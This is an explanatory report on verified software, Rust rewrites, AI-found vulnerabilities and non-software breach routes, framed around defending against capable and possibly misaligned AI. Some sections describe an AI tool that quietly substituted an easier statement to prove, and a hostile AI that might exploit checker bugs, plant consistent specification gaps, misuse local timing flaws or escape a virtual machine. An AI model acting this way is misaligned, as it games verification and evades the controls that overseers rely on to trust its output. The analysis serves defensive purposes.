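seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. It decides which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe how they proved that its C code always follows its specification, a proof they completed in 2009.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers all but the 1,200 or so that start it up. The proof and its supporting libraries total 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. They took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 and the rest on tools and research. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years.

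When the team compared the C code with a detailed design, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and automated analysis. At an earlier stage, they had made about 500 changes to the specifications, roughly half of them because of errors in the design.

Because seL4's C code does only what the specification allows, it has no buffer overflows and never frees memory that is still in use. Later proofs show that, in the configurations they cover, a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data without permission, or interfere with the other program's access to resources. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

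The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found defects in the multicore version, in support for virtual machines on x64 processors, and in the unverified start-up code. The same project produced all of this code, so the contrast is good evidence that the proofs reduced defects. But AI developers run their models on multicore servers, often inside virtual machines, so the features they would need most are among those that lacked proofs.

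The guarantees also depend on several assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- The hand-written assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm processors) and the start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- Secrets do not leak through timing, which the confidentiality proof leaves out.

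Researchers are still working on a proof about timing, according to the programme of the seL4 project's 2026 summit. Formal descriptions of hardware are usually based on device datasheets, which are often wrong or incomplete, according to another talk in the programme.

Updating a proof when the code changes can take a lot of work. One change affected less than 5 per cent of seL4's code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on. Small local changes needed little extra work. seL4's *Verified Configurations* notes that verification still takes longer than development, so the kernel runs on more kinds of machine than the proofs cover.

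### The helicopter trials

DARPA tested what a verified kernel can do for a larger system in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In 2013, hackers whom DARPA had hired as a red team broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

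The engineers then divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into partitions on top of seL4. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, and isolated it in its own partition. They rewrote the communication and encryption software in a language that prevents memory errors, but did not prove that it did everything correctly. Only commands that passed a cryptographic check could reach the computer that flew the helicopter.

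DARPA gave the red team six weeks, and they failed to break in. It then gave them full control of the camera's partition, along with the code and documentation, and they could not break out of the partition. In February 2017, the team attacked again while the helicopter was flying with people on board, this time also using an infected USB stick. They took over some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

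The trials are strong evidence that a small verified core can contain a break-in elsewhere, even when most of the software has no proof. They show that ordinary engineers can retrofit the method, since Boeing's own staff did most of the work. They are weaker evidence about attacks by a capable AI, which could try far more approaches than one team could in six weeks. The designers also left out radio jamming and assumed that the encryption was sound.

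A helicopter's mission computer is an easy case in another way, because it needs to exchange only a few kinds of message. An office network carries thousands, and somebody would have to decide which are safe. DARPA's claim that formal methods eliminate "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities" goes further than these trials support.

### A partly verified cryptographic library

A library with proofs can still have bugs in the parts the proofs leave out. This is true even of cryptographic code, which seems ideal for verification because its routines are short and official standards define what they must compute. Buterin's May 2026 essay, *A shallow dive into formal verification*, discusses libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that its digital signature code produced different keys and signatures from the same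 input on different machines. The fault affected certain Arm chips, and Cryspen had not finished the proofs for the code that ran on them.

In another part of libcrux, a malformed message could crash the program. Buterin also cites two old bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. He attributes each of the four failures either to developers verifying only part of the code or to their forgetting to specify a property that mattered.

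CompCert's record is still impressive. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test compilers on random programs, and CompCert's verified middle stages had none of the errors they found in every other compiler they tested. A buyer of "verified" software therefore needs to know which parts and which properties the proofs cover.

### Proofs written by AI

Twenty person-years is a lot for one small kernel, which helps explain why few organisations have done anything similar. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls moving from verification to testing about a decade ago because proofs did not scale. He now thinks AI may change that, and sees the models of late 2025 as the turning point. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a system he had never used before.

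Recent test results are high but uneven. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that the AI system Aleph proved 94 per cent of the goals in VeriSoftBench, a benchmark drawn from work on compilers, programming languages and verification tools. In October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) introduced CoCo-Prover, which had the best results on all five benchmarks it was tried on and reached 100 per cent on two. It also cost up to 30.9 per cent less than the strongest rival.

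Other 2026 systems did much worse on CoqGym, an older benchmark. One proved 48 per cent of 100 theorems and another 33 per cent of about 11,900, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The paper also notes that such benchmarks mostly leave out concurrency, where several things happen at once, and programs whose parts can all change the same memory. Operating systems and servers use both. On theorems from seL4 itself, AI systems proved about 27 per cent of one sample with GPT-4 and as many as 78 per cent of a different sample in 2026.

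*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* also estimates the cost of proving seL4 again with AI. The kernel's proof contains roughly 70,000 to 140,000 goals. At $12.60 per goal, the average for one published system, the proof would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Eleven person-years of expert work would cost about the same, so at that price AI would save time more than money.

Prices may already be much lower. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that averaged $1.20 and under three minutes per goal on a set of real C programs. At that rate, seL4's goals would cost $84,000 to $168,000, and 100 copies running in parallel could get through them in one to three days. seL4's goals may well be harder, and many depend on others.

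Both estimates also start from goals that people had already written. In the first main stage of the seL4 proof, 80 per cent of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts about the kernel that must remain true whatever it does. An AI verifying a new kernel would have to discover that kernel's invariants itself.

AI could help as much with maintenance. Amazon's cloud division runs a formally verified program that decides who may access what, similar to the clinic's but much larger. Amazon's engineers found that small edits to the program increasingly broke the proofs, which delayed new releases. Donaldson sees growing evidence that AI is good at repairing such proofs, which is tedious work with a clear test of success.

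Buterin expects AI to write very fast low-level code, along with a proof that the code behaves exactly like a slower version that people can read. He predicts that software will divide into a small "secure core" and less trustworthy parts with few permissions, which is much the same design that HACMS used. He also rejects the view that defenders must always outspend attackers. He seems right about the core, because once a proof rules out a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by spending more on looking for it, though they can still spend the money on attacking whatever the proof assumed.

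### Accepting work from an untrusted author

AI models make mistakes, and a misaligned one might try to sabotage the defences it was helping to build. People can still accept a model's work if it comes with a proof. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is routine, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows a permitted rule. It rejects any proof with a wrong step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

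The checker can be small. Klein and colleagues thought someone could write an independent one for the seL4 proof in a few hundred lines. Those lines would be far easier to review than 200,000 lines of proof, let alone the inner workings of an AI model. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* therefore includes the cores of the checking tools in its trusted computing base but leaves out the language model, and the guarantee holds however the model behaves.

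None of this protects against a misleading specification. Buterin mentions that he once asked an AI tool to prove a statement, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. A checker would accept the proof of the easier statement. An author could also slip in a false assumption, or define "owner" in the clinic's specification so loosely that every patient owns every record. People therefore have to read the final statement and every definition it uses.

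Reading a specification can be a big job. seL4's top-level specification is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. Verification saves reviewers the most work when the specification is much simpler than the program. Writing the specification in several independent ways, as Buterin suggests, also helps, because a mistake in one version is likely to conflict with another. But if an untrusted AI writes all the versions, it might deliberately leave the same gap in each.

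Checkers can have flaws too. Klein and colleagues considered it extremely unlikely that a bug in Isabelle's small core would affect their proof. This was reasonable for honest authors, who would run into such a bug only by accident, but a hostile AI could search for one. Donaldson's testing showed that several major commercial checkers for chip designs could accept false results, although those are large automated tools, not small proof checkers. Running each proof through two or three independently written checkers would make such bugs much harder to exploit.

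A faulty compiler could turn correct source code into incorrect machine code, unless somebody verifies the compiler or, as with seL4, its output. Even correct machine code can behave incorrectly on a processor that does not match its formal description.

### Proofs that depend on unsolved mathematics

Proofs about encryption have another weak point, because they nearly always assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Buterin gives an example from the messaging app Signal. Researchers have written a machine-checked proof about how two phones agree on a secret key, which in simplified form states:

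eavesdropper's advantage against Signal ≤ solver's advantage against the Diffie–Hellman problem

"Advantage" means how much better than guessing someone can do. If nobody can do much better than guessing on the Diffie–Hellman problem, nobody can learn much about the key by listening in. But if someone found a fast way to solve the problem, the right-hand side would become large, and the theorem, though still true, would no longer guarantee any secrecy.

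RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public set of challenges.

Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes hundreds of billions of times as much work as the 829-bit one, by the usual rough formula for the best published method. Experts therefore regard 1,024-bit RSA as outdated, and most systems now use longer keys. A better method could threaten the longer keys too, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

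Old equipment is more exposed. Suppose a controller in a power station accepts any command with a valid 1,024-bit RSA signature. Even with a flawless proof that its software rejects all other commands, an attacker who had factored the key could operate the controller. The helicopter's designers also assumed that attackers could not break its cryptography. Verified systems therefore need a way to replace their keys and algorithms, and old devices often lack one.

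Even if factoring stays hard, a scheme with a security proof can be broken if the proof assumes too weak an attacker. Buterin cites an encryption scheme that the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed in 1979, with a proof that anyone who could work out a message from its encrypted form could also factor a large number. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, soon pointed out that this property was also a weakness. An attacker who tricked the key's owner into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice could use the answers to factor the number and break the scheme.

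### What people could verify by 2030

The components best suited to verification are small, change slowly and have a clear purpose. The last column of the table is a judgement based on progress up to December 2026.

| Component | What a specification could require | Prospect by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic routines | The result matches the published standard | Likely for the common ones |
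| Parsers, which read incoming files and messages | The parser rejects malformed input and stays within its memory | Likely for well-defined formats |
| Isolation kernel for multicore servers | Programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission | Plausible, but timing leaks may take longer |
| Software that runs AI models for users | Answers match the model's mathematical definition, and users' data stay separate | Plausible for the central parts |
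| Linux or a whole web browser | No agreed full specification | Selected parts only |
| An AI assistant's behaviour | No agreed specification | Very unlikely |

Parsers would be particularly worth verifying, because they handle data from untrusted sources. DARPA claims that roughly 80 per cent of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities are related to parsing. That figure must rest on a very broad definition, but even a much smaller share would justify the work. DARPA's researchers have built tools for generating verified parsers, and found that they first had to remove ambiguities from the file formats.

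Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, is working on software that runs AI models, with funding from ARIA, a British research agency. Donaldson, one of its leaders, says such software has an unusually clean specification because a model's calculation of its next token is a well-defined mathematical function. A proof would make it harder for one user to see another's data. It would also guarantee that the server runs every model correctly, including a misaligned one.

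Cost is one obstacle to verifying Linux. The higher estimate for seL4 works out to $100 to $200 per line of C, compared with about 15 cents a line for GitHub's translation to Rust. At seL4's rate, verifying Linux's 27.8 million lines would cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. The real figure could be far higher, because studies of existing proofs suggest that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Cheaper AI would lower the cost, but Linux's developers have never written down everything Linux is supposed to do, and they change the code every day.

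An AI developer could avoid most of that work by following the helicopter's design, running Linux and the AI inside a partition and verifying only the layer that enforces the boundary. The AI would still need to send out its answers, code and requests to other programs. A proof could guarantee that every message passed through a filter, but someone would have to specify which messages the filter should block.

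Some rules are easy to state, such as a ban on sending files above a certain size, but nobody has a precise definition of a message that deceives its reader or of code that serves a hidden purpose. Buterin traces this difficulty to the meaning of "correct", which depends on intentions and expectations that people cannot fully express in mathematics.

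## Which software flaws remain when memory is safe?

Most of the remaining flaws are mistakes about what a program should do or what it should trust. A proof can rule out many of them, but hardly any software has one. The best-documented example of these flaws comes from an audit of basic commands that an open-source project had rewritten in Rust. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired outside auditors, who found 113 issues, none of them a memory error.

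### What programmers still get wrong

Suppose the parcel lockers' website has a page where managers can open any door. If the programmer forgot to check who is using the page, anyone who finds it can open every locker. This flaw is called a missing permission check, and nearly half of the critical exploited flaws in Hanley's sample were about as simple.

In an injection flaw, a program treats a stranger's input as a command. The lockers might let couriers type a delivery note, which the system passes to another program that also takes instructions as text. A note worded like an instruction could then open doors. Injection came first in MITRE's ranking of exploited weaknesses, ahead of every kind of memory error.

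Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was an injection flaw in software written in Java, a memory-safe language. Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to record events, treated some of the text it recorded as instructions. Programs often record text from strangers, such as user names. Attackers could therefore run code of their choice on a huge number of servers, even though Java's memory protections were working normally.

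Mistakes with files and timing often happen because a program checks something and uses it a moment later, when it may have changed. Suppose a courier checks the name on a locker and goes back to the van for the parcel. If someone swaps the name labels in the meantime, the parcel ends up in the wrong locker. On a computer the gap may last less than a thousandth of a second, but another program can be fast enough to make a change in that time.

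Two components can also each work as intended but create a flaw together because their programmers made different assumptions. The lockers' app might send an empty code when a resident has no parcel, while the door treats an empty code as a request from maintenance. A reviewer who read only one program would see nothing wrong.

### The audit of Ubuntu's Rust utilities

The audited commands, called coreutils, do jobs such as copying and deleting files and changing who may read them. Administrators often run them with full control of the machine. Ubuntu had long used the GNU project's C versions, but version 25.10 switched to Rust versions from a project called uutils. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* explains that an internal review raised serious concerns, so Canonical commissioned the audit from the security firm Zellic before Ubuntu's next long-term release.

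Zellic began with the most security-sensitive commands and reported 73 issues. It rated seven critical and 11 high, according to the breakdown Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list. A second round, on the remaining commands, found another 40. Canonical published 44 of the 113 issues as vulnerabilities.

Matthias Endler, a Rust consultant, analysed the 44 CVEs in uutils coreutils for corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* and found that timing mistakes were the largest group. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists the descriptions of all 44, and 12 of them (27 per cent) involve timing. Ten concern a gap between checking a file and using it, and two concern a brief period when other users could open a new file or folder before the command restricted access.

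Rust may have made these mistakes more likely. Its simplest file functions take a file's name and look it up on every call, so the same name can lead to a different file the second time. Endler notes that C programmers more naturally open a file once and keep working with the open file. Rust has functions for that too, but they are less prominent.

Many of the other flaws were differences from the GNU versions. The command for stopping a program interpreted one instruction differently and could stop every program the user could see. The command for deleting files would not delete the current folder under its usual name, but if the name was spelled another way, it deleted the folder's contents while displaying an error message. Five flaws came from assuming that names and data are always valid text in one standard encoding, though Linux does not require them to be.

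Endler thinks the worst flaw was in a command that confines a program to part of the file system. The command did two steps in the wrong order, which could let someone with limited access take full control of the machine. The GNU version does them in the right order. Rust's compiler accepts either order, so it didn't catch the mistake.

Not all of the 113 issues would let an attacker break in. One of the published vulnerabilities was that a text-processing command put the space character in the wrong category. Rust also seems to have prevented many memory-safety bugs. Endler lists nine that the GNU project has fixed in its C versions since 2021, and the auditors found none in the Rust versions. He adds that the Rust versions may still contain some, and that GNU has had 40 years to find and fix its mistakes.

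Those 40 years make rewriting harder, because old code contains many small corrections whose reasons nobody wrote down, and a programmer starting afresh can easily leave them out. Maćkowski and Grzelak (2026), in *Rewriting in Rust*, conclude that even experienced, well-funded teams introduce new bugs when they rewrite software, and recommend replacing it gradually. The uutils project now runs GNU's tests on its commands, which should catch many of the differences between its versions and GNU's.

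Canonical kept the GNU commands for copying, moving and deleting files in the April 2026 release because the Rust versions still had timing flaws. Funk reported three other published flaws in a fully updated copy of that release, though he works on the GNU version and says he may be overestimating their importance. In July, Ubuntu temporarily withdrew the Rust copy command again because it had broken installation image builds, according to Linuxiac's *Ubuntu Reverts Rust cp After It Breaks Live Image Builds*. By September, uutils had fixed the timing flaws, and Ubuntu 26.10 uses Rust for the full set of commands (Holwerda, 2026, *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*).

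The flaws were therefore fixable once somebody found them. But Canonical paid for a four-month audit of some of the best-known commands in computing, and few small libraries that AI translates into Rust will get a similar review.

Most of the timing flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so they matter little to a criminal elsewhere on the internet. But an AI agent working inside a company often has that access. If it shares a machine with administrators' programs, such a flaw could give it powers nobody meant to grant. Running the AI in its own virtual machine would remove most of this danger, provided the AI can't break out of it.

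### How much would Rust fix in Linux?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has pointed out that Rust does not prevent logic errors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, estimates that writing the kernel in Rust would have prevented 80 per cent of its past flaws. These claims are compatible, because the remaining 20 per cent could include logic errors.

The University of Utah team's estimate of 84 per cent for a subset of Linux driver flaws gives some support to the 80 per cent figure. But both figures cover only flaws in the old code, and the Ubuntu audit suggests that a rewrite would add some new ones.

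How much an 80 per cent reduction helps depends on the attacker. Suppose a kernel has *n* flaws, and an attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding and exploiting each one. The chance of succeeding with at least one is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table compares a kernel that has 1,000 flaws with one that has 200. All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker's chance with each flaw | Success with 1,000 flaws | Success with 200 flaws |
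|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99% | 87% |

Rust would stop most attempts by the weakest attacker but few by the strongest. Developers would have to cut the number of flaws to about ten to bring the strongest attacker's chance of success below 10 per cent. That might be realistic for a small kernel like seL4, but hardly for Linux.

Real flaws differ in severity, and an attacker may need several of them. The remaining logic errors might also be harder to find than the memory errors, which would make Rust more useful than the table suggests. It is less clear whether they are harder for an AI to find.

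### Can AI find logic flaws?

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day that criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case. The flaw let attackers get past two-factor authentication, the second check at login, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web.

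The cause was a logic flaw. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* explains that the developer had hard-coded an assumption about what to trust in the login code, which contradicted the rule that users must pass the second check. Google was highly confident that the attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw. The attackers' code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI output.

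Older scanners miss a mistaken exemption in a login rule because it neither causes a crash nor passes untrusted input to a dangerous function. A language model can read the code, infer what the developer intended, and find where one part contradicts another.

Hajdari writes in *Hackers are using AI to find security flaws no scanner can catch* that, according to Google's report, leading models "excel" at finding this kind of flaw but struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations. The difference probably depends on whether the rule is in the code. The login tool's code contained both the rule and the exception, but a hospital's code may not contain the policy on whether a nurse may open the records of a patient on another ward. An AI that had also read the hospital's policies might do better.

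One case shows that AI can find such flaws, but not how often it succeeds. The attack may also have done no harm. The attackers planned to use the exploit widely, but SiliconANGLE reports that their own errors probably interfered. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and the software's maker has since released a fix.

The case still weakens the argument that AI would have far fewer flaws to find in memory-safe code. If memory errors became rare, attackers could use the same models to look for logic flaws instead.

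### Unsafe code beneath a safe language

Even a flawless program in a memory-safe language can suffer memory errors if the software that runs it is unsafe. On 17 November 2026, the security firm Calif published details of Java4Shell, a memory error in OpenJDK, the free software on which many companies run their Java programs. Geller (2026), in *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications*, traces the error to machine-level code that OpenJDK uses to decode a common text format faster.

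The firm Calif used a Java flaw to take control of servers running several widely used products without a password. A researcher there found the flaw in an hour using AI and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in AI usage (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*). Earlier, in October, researchers using AI found two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, that people had missed for more than a decade, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026).

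Java4Shell affects only processors with a particular feature, and an attacker has to tailor the exploit to each product. By 19 November attackers were trying to use it, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack (Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*).

The case shows both a risk and an advantage of safe languages. The unsafe code sits in a layer that many programs share, so one error there can expose all of them, but they can also all be protected by a single fix once their owners install it. The layer is also far smaller than the programs built on it, so it is a good place to spend money on audits, rewriting or proofs.

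### What can reduce the remaining flaws?

Safer defaults are the closest equivalent, for logic flaws, to what memory-safe languages do for memory errors. Many database libraries let programmers send a command and a user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. A web framework can refuse every request unless the programmer has stated who may make it. If the programmer forgets, legitimate users get locked out and report the mistake, which could otherwise go unnoticed while it let attackers in.

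Similarly, Rust's library could make the file functions that avoid timing mistakes the easiest to use. But safer defaults help old programs only when someone adapts those programs, and no framework can detect that a hospital has given the wrong people access.

Removing code that nobody needs also removes its flaws, whatever their kind. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports Calif's observation that the faulty speed-up came with every copy of Java, though few programs needed it. Log4Shell also came from a feature that most users did not need.

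Rewriting a program can make it depend on more outside code. A commenter on Ubuntu's announcement counted 409 outside packages bundled with the source code of the Rust utilities and asked whether anyone had audited them. Some are probably there only for testing or for other operating systems, but any of the rest could introduce mistakes.

AI code review looks promising for mistakes that follow a pattern. Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) introduces an AI tool that searches Rust programs for more than a dozen kinds of flaw, and Google uses AI agents both to find flaws and to repair them. Many of the Ubuntu flaws would suit this approach, since the same few mistakes recurred across different commands. Reviewing models, like attackers' models, are likely to do worse when the code breaks a rule that isn't written in the code itself. Developers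 can help by writing these rules down, which is also the first step towards proving that the code follows them.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. Unlike review, it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Several of the Ubuntu flaws were dangerous mainly because administrators run the commands with full control of the machine. The same mistakes would do much less harm in a program that could change only one folder.

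However, some software needs broad powers to do its job. Calif demonstrated Java4Shell on Keycloak, a widely used system that handles logins for other programs. An intruder who controls a company's login system can sign in as almost any user to the programs that rely on it, even if those programs have no flaws.

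## How could an attacker get in without any software flaw?

An attacker can use access that somebody has left open, lost or given away. A cloud folder may be open to the whole internet, a stolen password may still work, a supplier's connection may lead into its customers' networks, or an employee may believe a false story and let the attacker in. In all these cases the software does what its makers intended, so rewriting it in Rust or proving it correct would not keep the attacker out.

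Attackers often get in without a software flaw. Verizon found a human element in 62 per cent of the breaches in its 2026 report, and a supplier or other third party in 48 per cent. These categories overlap, and both can include breaches that exploit software flaws, so neither figure is the share of breaches that secure software would not prevent. For example, an attack through a vulnerability in a supplier's product can count as a third-party breach.

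"Human element" also covers more than deception. In Verizon's 2025 report, 60 per cent of breaches involved it. According to a breakdown from that report reproduced by the security company DomainTools, misused login details appeared in 32 per cent of breaches, attempts to influence people in 23 per cent, staff errors in 14 per cent, and people running malicious software in 7 per cent. These add up to 76 per cent, so some breaches involved more than one.

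### Misconfigured systems

A misconfigured system allows more than its owner intended. Verizon attributes 8 per cent of breaches to errors, which include misconfiguration but also accidents such as sending records to the wrong person. The figure probably leaves out many cases where a careless setting helped an intruder who had got in another way.

Organisations are slow to correct bad settings. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions on their cloud accounts. If they fixed the same share of the remaining problems each month, about 35 per cent would be left after a year. Suppliers fixed half of the cases of missing or badly set-up multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) within a month. But only 23 per cent of suppliers fixed all of theirs, and an attacker may need only one unprotected account. Experts make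 these mistakes too, as AISI did when it set up Zero Energy.

With AI, an attacker can easily look for such mistakes at thousands of organisations at once, and most of the models that reached real systems in summer 2026 needed only simple openings. Defenders can also use AI to find these mistakes, and they have an advantage because their AI can read the whole configuration, while an outsider has to probe for gaps.

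The most promising defence is a secure default. If a storage service keeps every folder private until its owner opens it, an owner who forgets to check the settings is protected from the first day. The evidence is indirect because it comes from how long people take to fix bad settings, not from a trial of better ones. A secure default still lets owners open a folder whether or not they have a good reason.

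### Stolen and misused credentials

Credentials, such as passwords, are what a person or program uses to prove its identity. They were the way in for only 13 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied, but attackers misused them at some stage in 39 per cent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Intruders often collect credentials once inside and use them to reach other systems.

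So far, AI seems mostly to have made familiar attacks faster. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), the median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and fewer than 1 per cent posed a high or critical risk. The study missed any attackers Anthropic didn't notice, and it ended before the models that solved Zero Energy came out.

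The strongest defence against stolen passwords is a phishing-resistant sign-in key, which can be a small device or part of a phone. The key holds a secret number that it never reveals. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs a reply that is valid only for that website's address. A user who falls for a fake page therefore has no password to type into it, and the reply signed for that page won't work on the real site. The argument for these keys rests mainly on this design rather than on controlled trials, which have concentrated on training people to spot fake messages.

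Keys protect only the login. Many programs then issue a token, a temporary pass that keeps the user signed in or lets one program use another on the user's behalf. Anyone who steals the token can get in without the key. In 2025 attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales application, and used them to copy customer data from Salesforce, a much larger platform. According to jcmunera, the campaign hit Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler, among others.

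People also lose their keys, so every organisation needs a way to replace them. Some criminal groups already exploit this by persuading help-desk staff to reset the second login check on someone else's account. Issuing keys while keeping a lax reset process mostly moves the attack from the login page to the help desk.

### Compromised suppliers

Third parties were involved in 15 per cent of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report and 30 per cent the year after, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The share rose again to 48 per cent in 2026. An attacker may compromise a product the victim uses, steal the victim's data from a supplier that stores it, or enter the victim's network through a supplier's connection.

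Secure software would prevent some of these breaches, because many attacks on suppliers' products begin with a vulnerability. It would have done little against Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread itself through more than 500 packages in npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, in September 2025. JavaScript is already memory-safe, but developers installed those packages because they trusted the source, and their computers ran the code as instructed.

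Employees who use AI at work are adding suppliers that nobody has vetted. Verizon reports that 45 per cent of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, and that 67 per cent of users reach AI services through non-work accounts. They send source code to outside AI models more often than any other kind of data. An employer may therefore depend on an AI company's security without knowing it.

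None of the defences here has much evidence behind it. A customer can limit the damage by restricting what a supplier's connection reaches and making its tokens expire quickly. But customers cannot correct a supplier's settings themselves, and the eight-month figure shows how long they might wait for the supplier to do it.

### People who are deceived

Phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks someone into opening a link or revealing a secret, began 16 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's report, and pretexting began another 6 per cent. The most informative experiment on what AI adds is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university, who knew a test was coming but not when. Small open models looked up some recipients online and wrote each a personal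 email, for about three cents apiece.

The table shows the share of people who clicked. The last two columns give the chance that at least one person in a group clicks, calculated with the same formula as for kernel flaws and assuming that people click independently.

| Type of email | Clicked | At least one of 10 people | At least one of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 31% | 85% |
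| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 34% | 88% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 65% | over 99% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 94% | over 99% |

Generic emails would probably be enough for an attacker who needs to fool just one employee of a large organisation, no matter which one. Personalised emails matter more when only a few people have the access the attacker wants, such as the administrators of an AI developer's servers. The chances of a click would be lower in practice, since the university had told its spam filter to let the test emails through. The attacker would also have more to do after a click to complete the break-in.

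The comparison between AI and generic emails probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The AI could write personal emails only to people with information online, and generic emails also mostly did better with those people than with others, at 3.3 to 7.6 per cent depending on the group. Among comparable people, the AI's advantage was closer to twofold than threefold.

The human writer's lead is also uncertain. It comes from 99 delivered emails, all by one expert who spent seven minutes on each, and the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with stronger models, in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on emails written entirely by AI, the same as for human experts, against 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails.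 The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, and they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so today's models may well do better than the experts.

Adding detail about the recipient's work seems to make a message more believable. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages, and the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than the least personalised. This is weaker evidence than real clicks, because participants knew they were judging the messages and only said what they would do with them.

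Training, the usual defence against phishing, works badly. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent test phishing emails to more than 19,500 staff of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned staff to receive either training whenever they clicked or no training. The training lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points. More than half of the staff clicked at least once, and having recently completed the compulsory annual course made no measurable difference.

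One reason is that people ignored the training material. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later test email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Email filters look more useful. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails, and it identified phishing with 97.25 per cent accuracy and never flagged a legitimate email. An attacker who can send thousands of messages will still get some past such a filter, and can test them against similar models first. Email filters also don't stop phone calls or text messages. In the simulated attacks Verizon examined, the median success rate by phone or text was 40 per cent higher than by email, although only 35 campaigns contributed to that result.

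### People who are persuaded or recruited

Phishing needs only a moment's inattention, but to get lasting help from someone, an AI would have to persuade them, and experiments on how well AI does this have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found virtually no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a lot with the model and the type of conversation, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive the best systems are.

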